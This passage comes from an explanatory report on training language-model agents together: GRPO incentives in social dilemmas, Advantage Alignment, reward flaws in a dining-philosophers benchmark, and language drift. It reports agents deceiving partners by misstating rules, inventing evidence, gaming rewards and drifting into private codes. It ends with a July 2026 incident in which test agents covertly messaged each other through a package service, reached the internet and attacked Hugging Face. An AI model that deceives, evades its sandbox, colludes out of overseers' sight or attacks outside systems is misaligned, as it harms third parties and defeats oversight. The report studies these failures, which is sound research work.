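Another possible mistake is to put both players of a single game into one group. Mutual cooperation gives rewards of 3 and 3, and mutual defection gives 1 and 1. Equal rewards give both players an advantage of zero, so training doesn't favor mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Only unequal outcomes provide a signal. When one player defects against a cooperator, the mean reward is 2.5, so the defector gets an advantage of +2.5 and the cooperator gets −2.5. This differs from the previous derivation, where mutual cooperation did score above mutual defection but each player still gained by defecting.

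Each player's advantage here is half the difference between its reward and the other player's. Economists have studied games in which players care only about this difference, called relative-payoff games. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) points out that these games are always zero-sum, even if both players could gain in the original game.

The idea also has a history in biology. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare alternative cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept to finite populations, where a player can get ahead of the average by lowering other players' payoffs as well as by raising its own. According to *Unbeatable Imitation*, Schaffer observed that these stable strategies are the symmetric equilibria of the relative-payoff game. GRPO would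 create the same incentive for spite if it compared co-players with each other. A move that lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and its partner's by 3 would raise the agent's advantage by 1.

In zero-sum games, a closely related mistake stops learning altogether: scoring each response twice in the same group, once as each player. The two rewards are r and −r, so the group's mean is zero and the two advantages for each response cancel. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that the update from the rewards is then exactly zero in every group. They avoided the problem by having each response propose strategies for both players and rewarding it for how close the pair came to an equilibrium.

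Multi-agent GRPO makes neither mistake, because it compares the first player only with the first player in other replays, and likewise for the second.

### Greedy agents and generous ones

Piche and colleagues trained models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When each agent was trained on its own reward, average earnings in all three games ended at the level of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy strategies.

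In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully and then asked for all the coins anyway. Two greedy agents earned 27.5 each in a game where they could have had 50.

Giving both players the summed reward solved this problem almost completely. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agents earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split. But when one of these agents played against a greedy one, it earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

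An agent that asked for all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand, and for none otherwise, would average 25 against a greedy opponent, so the rules alone don't explain a score as low as 17.5. The generous agents must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten even when the coins were worth more to them. In training they had only met partners that earned the same reward, so training gave them no incentive to protect themselves. Summed rewards therefore suit a developer who controls all the agents, but not one whose agent will deal with parties the developer doesn't control.

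With more players, a summed reward also gives agents no reason to share equally, because the total is the same however they divide it. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested this in a fishing game with five simple learning programs, which store a value for each action in a table. Each month, every agent requests a catch of up to 50 tons, and the remaining fish double in number up to the lake's capacity. If the agents take too much, the fishery collapses permanently. When rewarded for the total catch, the agents learned how much the group should take but settled on an unequal split.

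### Taking advantage of a frozen model

A greedy agent can also learn to exploit a much larger model. Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The larger model's parameters stayed fixed. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and its reward rose while the larger model's fell.

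It did so partly by misstating the rules. In some games, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and therefore that the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a published example, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not mention that its opponent might be lying.

The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models at the time, although it took about 150 steps and the researchers ran it only once. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned longer might have noticed that scissors don't beat rock. The result shows that size alone doesn't protect a fixed model from an opponent that can practise against it many times.

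Training can also make a mid-sized model a better bargainer than much stronger general models. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent obtained more than twice as much surplus (the gain from a deal) as models such as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort did in the same negotiations. It also remained competitive against stronger opponents it had not met in training. This comparison measures bargaining skill and does not show that the agent deceived anyone.

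### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own moves affect what the other player learns. Ordinary training treats the other player as part of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two early examples of opponent shaping. LOLA (2018) gives the agent an explicit model of how its opponent's policy will change, while M-FOS (2022) does not. LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models.

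Advantage Alignment needs only a change to the advantage. The credit for player 1's move in turn t is

Cₜ = A¹ₜ + wₜ × A²ₜ, with wₜ = βγ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ (summed over earlier turns k)

A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that gives older turns less weight. Training reinforces moves that help the partner when the game has gone better than average for player 1 (wₜ is positive), and moves that hurt the partner when it has gone worse (wₜ is negative). A partner that is also being trained then learns that treating player 1 well increases its own reward.

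Summing rewards gives the same formula with wₜ fixed at 1, so it reinforces generosity regardless of the partner's past behavior, which Advantage Alignment takes into account.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. When both players choose at random, cooperating has an average advantage of −0.75 for the player and +1.75 for the partner, and defecting has the opposite values. Suppose player 1's advantage in the only earlier round was either +2 or −2. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the weight wₜ is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.81 if that advantage was +2, and −0.81 if it was −2.

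| Earlier round | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Went well (+2) | −0.75 + 0.81 × 1.75 = +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Went badly (−2) | −0.75 − 0.81 × 1.75 = −2.17 | +2.17 |

The first round has no history, so the formula gives the agent no direct reason to cooperate. The agent has to learn to cooperate from its own advantage, which includes rewards from the later rounds in which its partner responds.

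The new term multiplies two advantages, so it is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Piche and colleagues divide all rewards by a constant and choose a different β for each game, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, agents can increase the new term by making their own results worse, which resembles reward hacking. This works because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

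In half the training games, the agent plays against an earlier version of itself, drawn from a buffer of saved adapters. This is meant to keep the agent from adapting only to its latest copy.

### Cooperative but hard to exploit

The table gives each player's average reward per round. In Split No-Comm, the generous and greedy players are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the generous players are agents trained with summed rewards, and the greedy players are agents trained with their own rewards. The first entry for a generous pair follows from the rules of the game.

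| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two generous players | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Generous and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and generous | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

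Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less than full cooperation would have given them, but they were much better protected against selfish partners. Against a greedy agent in Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2, almost as much as another greedy agent would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and lost to a constant defector only in the first round. They also forgave partners that went back to cooperating. In one published game of Trust-and-Split, the agent asked for more after its partner had been greedy, then cooperated again two rounds later, once the partner had started cooperating.

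These figures are averages over eight training runs, and in each splitting game two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5 against copies of themselves, as greedy agents do, the other six must have averaged about 46, which is close to full cooperation. The greedy runs may also explain why the method seems to take advantage of generous agents in that game. If those two runs scored 50.6 against generous partners who scored 17.5, as the greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 and their generous partners about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still leaves the Advantage Alignment agents well ahead of their generous partners, so they did exploit generous agents in that game.

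The researchers also trained a new agent with ordinary multi-agent GRPO against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split. The new agent found no way to exploit the frozen one and learned to cooperate. This is a harder test than playing against an agent that is greedy from the start, because the new agent could look for weaknesses throughout training. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the splitting games.

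Removing one component of the method at a time showed that reward depends on different components in different games. Each figure is the average reward over three runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

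Only the alignment term was necessary in every game. Without it, every run produced greedy agents, even with the buffer of past opponents. The buffer mattered in Split No-Comm and made little difference in the other games. Grouping by seed mattered in Trust-and-Split, where a player's hand can change the value of a coin tenfold. It can't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because the game itself has no randomness.

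In the runs that failed, the agents were greedy and their training also broke down. The probabilities that the software computed while generating text diverged from those it computed during training. The updates then became unreliable, and the agents stopped following the required format. All three runs with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also failed. They began to produce malformed text after about 400 steps, although the researchers had reused the settings for Qwen without adjusting them. The evidence for Advantage Alignment in language models therefore comes from one model family. The method also needs the other player's advantages during training. These are available when a model plays itself, but a company would not normally have them for another company's agent.

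### Cooperation from varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised only its own reward. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, each with its own probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they defected, as Piche and colleagues' models did, when they trained only against another learner.

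The agents also defected when the program told them which opponent they faced. This suggests that having to work out who the opponent is was essential. By testing the stages separately, Weis and colleagues traced how this could lead to cooperation:

1. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to study its opponent's moves and adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts can be exploited. A second agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
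3. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

In Piche and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the agents trained with β = 0 all became greedy, even though they played half their games against past versions of themselves. The kind of opponent may explain the difference. Past versions of an agent that is becoming greedy are mostly greedy too, while random strategies include some that reward cooperation and some that punish defection. Piche and colleagues' games were also a tenth as long, which left agents less time to learn how an opponent plays and profit from it.

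Weis and colleagues used small networks with two learning methods other than GRPO. They expect the result to carry over to language models, which already adapt to the contents of a prompt. A direct test would be to train a language model with multi-agent GRPO against opponents half of which play random fixed strategies. If the model cooperated, developers could do without Advantage Alignment, at least in simple games.

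Opponent shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation either. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced another method of this kind, ShapeLLM, and tested it in repeated games with few possible moves. Agents trained with it steered other learning agents towards mutual benefit in some games, but towards results that favoured themselves in others, including a prisoner's dilemma. The strategy a shaping agent learns depends on the game and on what its designers reward.

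### Games with more than two players

The incentive to defect also exists in larger groups. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and split equally among all players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version in which each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and raises each other player's by 0.5. If all combinations of moves are equally common, contributing has an average advantage of −0.25 when each player is trained on its own reward and +0.25 when each is trained on the sum of all players' rewards. GRPO would therefore push in the same direction as in the two-player game under each reward.

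Reciprocity is harder to apply in games with more than two players, because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts those who did contribute. Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment only in two-player games, so it is unclear whether it would work in larger ones.

Post-training may make language models less cooperative before they train on any game. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models at three stages: the base model, the model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards (GRPO, in some cases). Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In one, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit each of two others. When the models could see the last 40 rounds and played under the payoffs that most favoured giving, the base models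 gave 54% of the time. The rate was 16% after imitation training and 12% after the further training.

Models from the later training stages also cooperated less when given a longer history. Extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after imitation and 11 after the final stage, but by only 1 in the base models. Most of this change was present before any reinforcement learning, so GRPO is not the main cause. In the giving game, the base models gave 53–54% of the time whatever the payoffs, which looks more like insensitivity to the incentives than generosity.

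Reinforcement learning can also improve other social skills. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), trained agents played games such as Avalon, where some players have secret roles, against untrained models. The trained agents became particularly good at inferring hidden roles from the discussion and predicting what others would do. Their social behaviour changed in different ways depending on the reward.

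Letting players talk helps in some games and not in others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice as long as the others cooperate too. Allowing each player a one-word message raised cooperation from 0% to 48%. In a public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 because other players exploited and punished those who announced that they would cooperate. Similarly, in Trust-and-Split, truthful messages did not stop greedy agents from asking for all the coins.

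Madmoun and Lahlou also gave the models written lessons from simpler games before they played the public goods game. The simpler games included short prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting is the rational choice, and the models concluded that cooperation was hopeless in the longer game too. They earned 27% less than models that had no lessons. Neutral advice such as "consider your options carefully" did not cause this drop. The experiment did not change any model's parameters, but the result suggests that designers should choose carefully which games agents play first in training.

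A different remedy is to change the game so that selfish players have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of doing this with six current models, all of which defected in one-off dilemmas:

- **repetition**, in which the same players meet again;
- **reputation**, in which players see how a new partner has behaved before;
- **mediation**, in which players can let a third party choose for them;
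- **contracts**, in which players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models had to play with a variety of partners.

Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma above required anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that player 2.5. The defector would keep 2.5, less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The cheated cooperator would end up with 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by defecting as well. Each player would then earn more by cooperating, whatever the other did, so GRPO would push agents towards cooperation even if each were trained on its own reward. In a simulation where strategies that earned more became more common, Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation increased under their mechanisms. They did not train the models, so it remains untested whether GRPO would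 have the same effect on agents that must first agree on a contract.

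## A resource-sharing task in which doing nothing scores well

Agents can block one another even when they share a goal. Two coding agents, for example, may each lock a file that the other needs and then wait forever. Computer scientists call this a deadlock, and the textbook example is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1971. *GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) turns this problem into a test for language models and trains two open models on it, using a reward that gives a high score even when no philosopher eats.

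### Five philosophers and five forks

Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. One language model plays all five, with a separate prompt for each seat. An episode lasts up to five rounds, and in each round every philosopher acts once, in random order. Each philosopher sees whether its two forks are free and how many meals it has eaten. It can pick up or put down either fork, eat (which releases both forks), or wait (an action called "think"). The philosophers can't send messages.

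If every philosopher starts by picking up its left fork, each holds one fork and waits for the other, and the episode ends in deadlock. Copies of one model can easily do this, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the same puzzle, the two researchers had already reported that language models struggle to coordinate when they act simultaneously. If one philosopher leaves its forks alone, the table can't deadlock, because a deadlock requires each of the five to hold exactly one fork.

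### Why an empty table scores 1.0

Each episode gets one shared reward:

r = 1.0 × no deadlock + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × unfairness − 0.1 × idleness

- **No deadlock** is 1 if the episode ends without a deadlock and 0 otherwise.
- **Throughput** is the number of meals divided by rounds × philosophers, which is 25 here.
- **Unfairness** is the variance of the number of meals per philosopher.
- **Idleness** is the share of attempted actions that were "think".

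If no agent issues a valid command, there is no deadlock and the other three terms are zero, so the reward is 1.0, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out. The reward can go slightly higher, although they call 1.0 the formula's maximum. A meal takes at least three actions, so no philosopher can eat twice in five rounds, but all five can eat once if the turn order is favourable. The table shows the reward for each number of meals, assuming no deadlock and no thinking.

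| Meals | Throughput bonus | Unfairness penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 1.032 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.100 |

Doing nothing is therefore a local maximum of the reward. The first meal lowers the reward because feeding only one of the five philosophers reduces it more through unfairness than it raises it through throughput. The reward exceeds that of doing nothing only once four philosophers have eaten. The prompt contained an instruction to eat as many meals as possible but no mention of the reward.

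GRPO can turn these small differences into a strong training signal. Suppose the three rollouts in a group avoid deadlock and end with zero, one and two meals. The standard formula gives them advantages of +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, respectively, so training would favour the rollout with no meals.

### High scores without a single meal

The table gives results for five philosophers over 30 episodes per model. The meals are calculated from the published throughput.

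| Model | Mean reward | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.85 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.83 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.13 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B after GRPO | 0.09 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came third without eating anything. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 1.0 in every setting, also without eating, because the software couldn't parse any of its output as a command. Neither model was trained on this task. Their scores show a flaw in the reward, but they don't show that GRPO trained an agent to exploit it. The trained Qwen model still deadlocked in nine episodes out of ten.

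The reward measured little besides the absence of deadlock, because eating hardly affected anyone's score. For Claude, the throughput bonus added 0.053 on average and the unfairness penalty removed 0.063. Mistral-Small's scores of 0.99 with ten and fifteen philosophers are not good evidence of coordination either, since philosophers who never ate and only thought a little would score the same. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that Mistral-Small matches the leading commercial models at this task, but the meal counts contradict this.

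Scoring an agent that does nothing takes little effort and would have revealed the problem before training. On this task, such an agent gets 1.0 and an agent that thinks on every turn gets 0.9, so both beat every model in the table. The same test has exposed weaknesses in τ-bench, an established benchmark for customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some of the airline tasks, the agent should refuse a refund and the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed, so doing nothing passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty record passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

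Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest giving the no-deadlock bonus only if at least one philosopher has eaten. A run with no meals would then score zero, but one meal would still score 0.972 and two meals 0.968, so the agents would have no reason to feed a second philosopher. They also suggest making throughput the main term of the reward, which would reward each additional meal, but they tested neither change. A bonus for starting helpers has a similar fault, because an agent can earn it by delegating pointlessly, without making progress.

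### What sixteen training steps achieved

The training runs were very small. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, once each for 16 steps. Each step used two groups of three episodes, so each model learned from 96 episodes.

The 14-billion-parameter model didn't improve. With five philosophers, it deadlocked in 26 of 30 episodes before training and 27 after. Its reward fell slightly with ten philosophers (from 0.35 to 0.25) and with fifteen (from 0.32 to 0.29), but all these differences are well within what chance could produce.

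The 8-billion-parameter model did improve in the setting it had trained on, with five philosophers and five rounds, where its mean reward rose from 0.09 to 0.54. The gain didn't carry over to episodes of fifteen rounds, where the trained model scored 0.17 and the untrained one 0.24. With six philosophers and five rounds, the trained and untrained models scored nearly the same. Each of these averages covers only ten episodes, and most episodes score close to 0 or close to 1, so the rise to 0.54 amounts to about five more episodes without deadlock, and not necessarily to more meals.

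The small groups also gave GRPO little useful training signal. At the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's deadlock rate, about 65% of groups of three would contain only deadlocks. Rewards in such a group differ only through the three smaller terms, which penalise thinking and lower the reward for a first meal. Dividing by the standard deviation would amplify these differences and strongly discourage waiting, even though waiting is how a philosopher avoids deadlock.

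These results provide little evidence about GRPO in general. Hasan and BusiReddyGari limit their conclusion to the default recipe and the saved model, and they suggest trying repeated runs and gradually larger tables next.

### Which checkpoint to keep

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. In both runs the training reward peaked at step 9 and then fell.

| Model | Training reward at step 9 | At step 15 (the last) |
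|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari evaluated the last checkpoint, which the training software kept by default. They call it strictly worse on the training task than several earlier checkpoints, but they didn't run those on the benchmark.

The evidence for a real decline is weak. If each figure is the average of that step's six episodes, 0.47 means about three of them avoided deadlock, and 0.16 means about one did. Even a model that avoided deadlock in a third of its episodes throughout training would have three or more such episodes in about a third of the steps, and one or none in about another third.

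Still, keeping the last checkpoint is a poor rule. When training really collapses, as it did for several of the single search agents, the last checkpoint can be useless while an earlier one works well. Picking the step with the highest training reward isn't safe either, because the best of 16 noisy averages is partly luck, and with a faulty reward it may belong to the checkpoint that has learned to do least. It is safer to run several checkpoints on new episodes, choose the one that does best on the result the designers want (here, meals), and then measure it on another set of episodes.

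### A crew that won by staying silent

A team can also learn a useless strategy when the reward is sound. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a game based on Among Us. Four crew members do jobs around a small map while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, each survivor gets two turns to speak, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its jobs or ejecting the impostor.

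The algorithm was independent PPO, not GRPO. "Independent" means that each agent learns as if the others were part of the environment. The agents were copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model.

When all the crew members learned at the same time, they sometimes stopped talking and produced only a blank line on their turns. The impostor was then the only one who spoke, and the crew voted out whoever had spoken. In other cases they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These crews won nearly every game in the first stage of training, when the impostor wasn't yet learning.

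A simplified example shows why training would reinforce silence. Suppose three crew members survive, and the group always ejects a random speaker, or a random player if nobody spoke. The table gives the chance of ejecting the impostor.

| Crew members who speak | Impostor speaks | Impostor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 25% |

As long as the impostor talks, each crew member who stays silent improves the team's chances. GRPO would reinforce this silence as readily as PPO, because the silent rollouts win. But an impostor that knows the rule can also keep quiet, and then a new crew member who speaks normally will be ejected instead.

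The silent crew members were cooperating to win, as the designers wanted. The problem was that their convention depended on the particular players they met in training. This differs from the repeated games, where GRPO agents converged on defection and each gained at the other's expense.

Sarkar and colleagues fixed it by freezing one crew member so that it didn't adopt the others' new habits. They also alternated between training impostors against the crew and training the crew against those impostors. To encourage useful discussion, they trained each crew member to predict the impostor's identity and rewarded messages that raised the crew's confidence in the right answer. Crews trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning alone. However, the crew sometimes invented evidence, and the reward for persuasive messages did not discourage this.

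### Messages that drift away from ordinary language

Language drift, in which training moves a model's text away from ordinary language, also occurred in these experiments. When Sarkar and colleagues set the drift penalty too low, every crew trained by reinforcement learning stopped using English after a few rounds of training, produced random tokens in discussions and stopped improving. In another failure, the agents used the codes for game actions in conversation, because training had made those codes more likely everywhere. Training the model to also predict its next observation preserved its ability to use ordinary language.

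Drift can produce random tokens that are useless to every agent, but it can also produce a code that partners understand and outsiders don't. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted far from it once their reward depended only on a non-linguistic task. Such a reward depends on the listener acting correctly on a message, and a listener trained alongside the speaker can adapt to whatever the speaker writes.

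A model's language can also drift when it trains alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school maths problems with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. They rewarded only the final answer. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate worked solutions, with five runs per model for each method. They then cut the written reasoning short at various points and asked other models to guess the final answer from it without seeing the question.

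For Llama and Gemma, readers could follow the reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This was also true when the readers were other runs of the same model trained the same way, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. However, the comparison favours imitation because the imitation runs had all copied the same solutions. Qwen showed almost no extra drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift accompanies learning new behaviour, but the evidence comes from one dataset and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

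Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The proof matters less for readable messages than it may seem, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that writes plain English still counts as having drifted far if it almost never makes a mistake that people sometimes make. They haven't yet tested this result in experiments.

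The drift penalty is usually left out because a program can check the answer, but that reason doesn't apply to messages that a new partner or a human supervisor will need to read. However, a strong penalty can keep agents from improving, as it did on the MiniWoB web tasks. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a narrower remedy, in which agents apply a term to the same events and may rely on it only if they agree closely enough. Later checks detect whether the term's meaning has shifted. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models.

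### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Private conventions and codes both call for a cross-play test, which pairs agents from separate training runs. For agents i and j in a two-player game, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score as

½ × (score with i in role 1 and j in role 2 + score with j in role 1 and i in role 2)

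If each agent does well with its own training partner but badly with other agents, it has probably learned a private convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the scores for all pairs in a grid that shows which agents have compatible conventions.

One game in Hayler and colleagues' study shows how large the gap can be. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by leaving a light on or off. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. The pair scores 10 if both agents take "on" to mean "cat", but −10 if one takes it to mean "cat" and the other "dog". Alice should therefore remove the wall when Bob is a stranger, because she can't know how he will read the light.

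Current models often don't remove the wall, even without any training on the game. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for "cat" and scored well when paired with itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5. Giving all the agents the same written principles for coordination led them to remove the wall consistently.

Cross-play wouldn't have exposed the fault in the dining philosophers reward, because inactive philosophers from different runs would still score 1.0 together. A do-nothing agent wouldn't have exposed the silent crew's convention either, because a crew that neither works nor votes loses. Cross-play can also miss that convention if both crews have learned to stay silent. Detecting it then requires a crew member that talks, or an impostor that has had time to learn the convention. The crews from Sarkar and colleagues'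 final method won 51–56% of games against impostors trained to beat them, which is better evidence of skill than the silent crews' near-perfect record.

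## What is known of multi-agent training at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its multi-agent training than Moonshot has about Kimi's swarm. It has published no reward formula and doesn't appear to have said which algorithm it uses. Most of what is public comes from interviews with one of its researchers and from reports on a security incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

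### Training among other agents

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, worked on programs that play poker and Diplomacy before he joined the company in 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he said in September 2026 that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in only a fraction of training samples can a model launch a few helpers, delegate work to them and exchange messages through a collaboration tool. In most other samples, OpenAI intends each agent to work in isolation.

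This resembles Kimi's swarm, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it also trains the helpers, or whether the agents share a reward or each get their own.

Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that it was difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed inclined to work alone. Kimi's developers had a similar problem, serial collapse, and countered it by temporarily rewarding delegation. Brown attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and did not say what else had changed.

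### How much the swarm contributed to a proof

In September, OpenAI said that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost 3 million messages, about 300 each, according to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică*, which relays a BBC report. No independent expert had yet verified the result.

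Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are expensive. His 10% is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement. It also concerns the use of many agents at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training them together. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to run an equally large swarm of models that had only trained alone.

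Other results suggest that large swarms mainly save time. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how well swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol divide work, using a formula from economics in which N workers progress N^λ times as fast as one. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for 10,000 agents, they would work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one.

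A September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, suggests the opposite. In its experiments, teams of agents outscored single agents that had plenty of time and computing power, and finished one task that the single agent never completed. The paper covers only a few tasks, so it is still unclear whether teams can do things that a single agent with enough time can't.

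### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products.

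Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. They also used it to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them access to the messages and to about 1,300 transcripts. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

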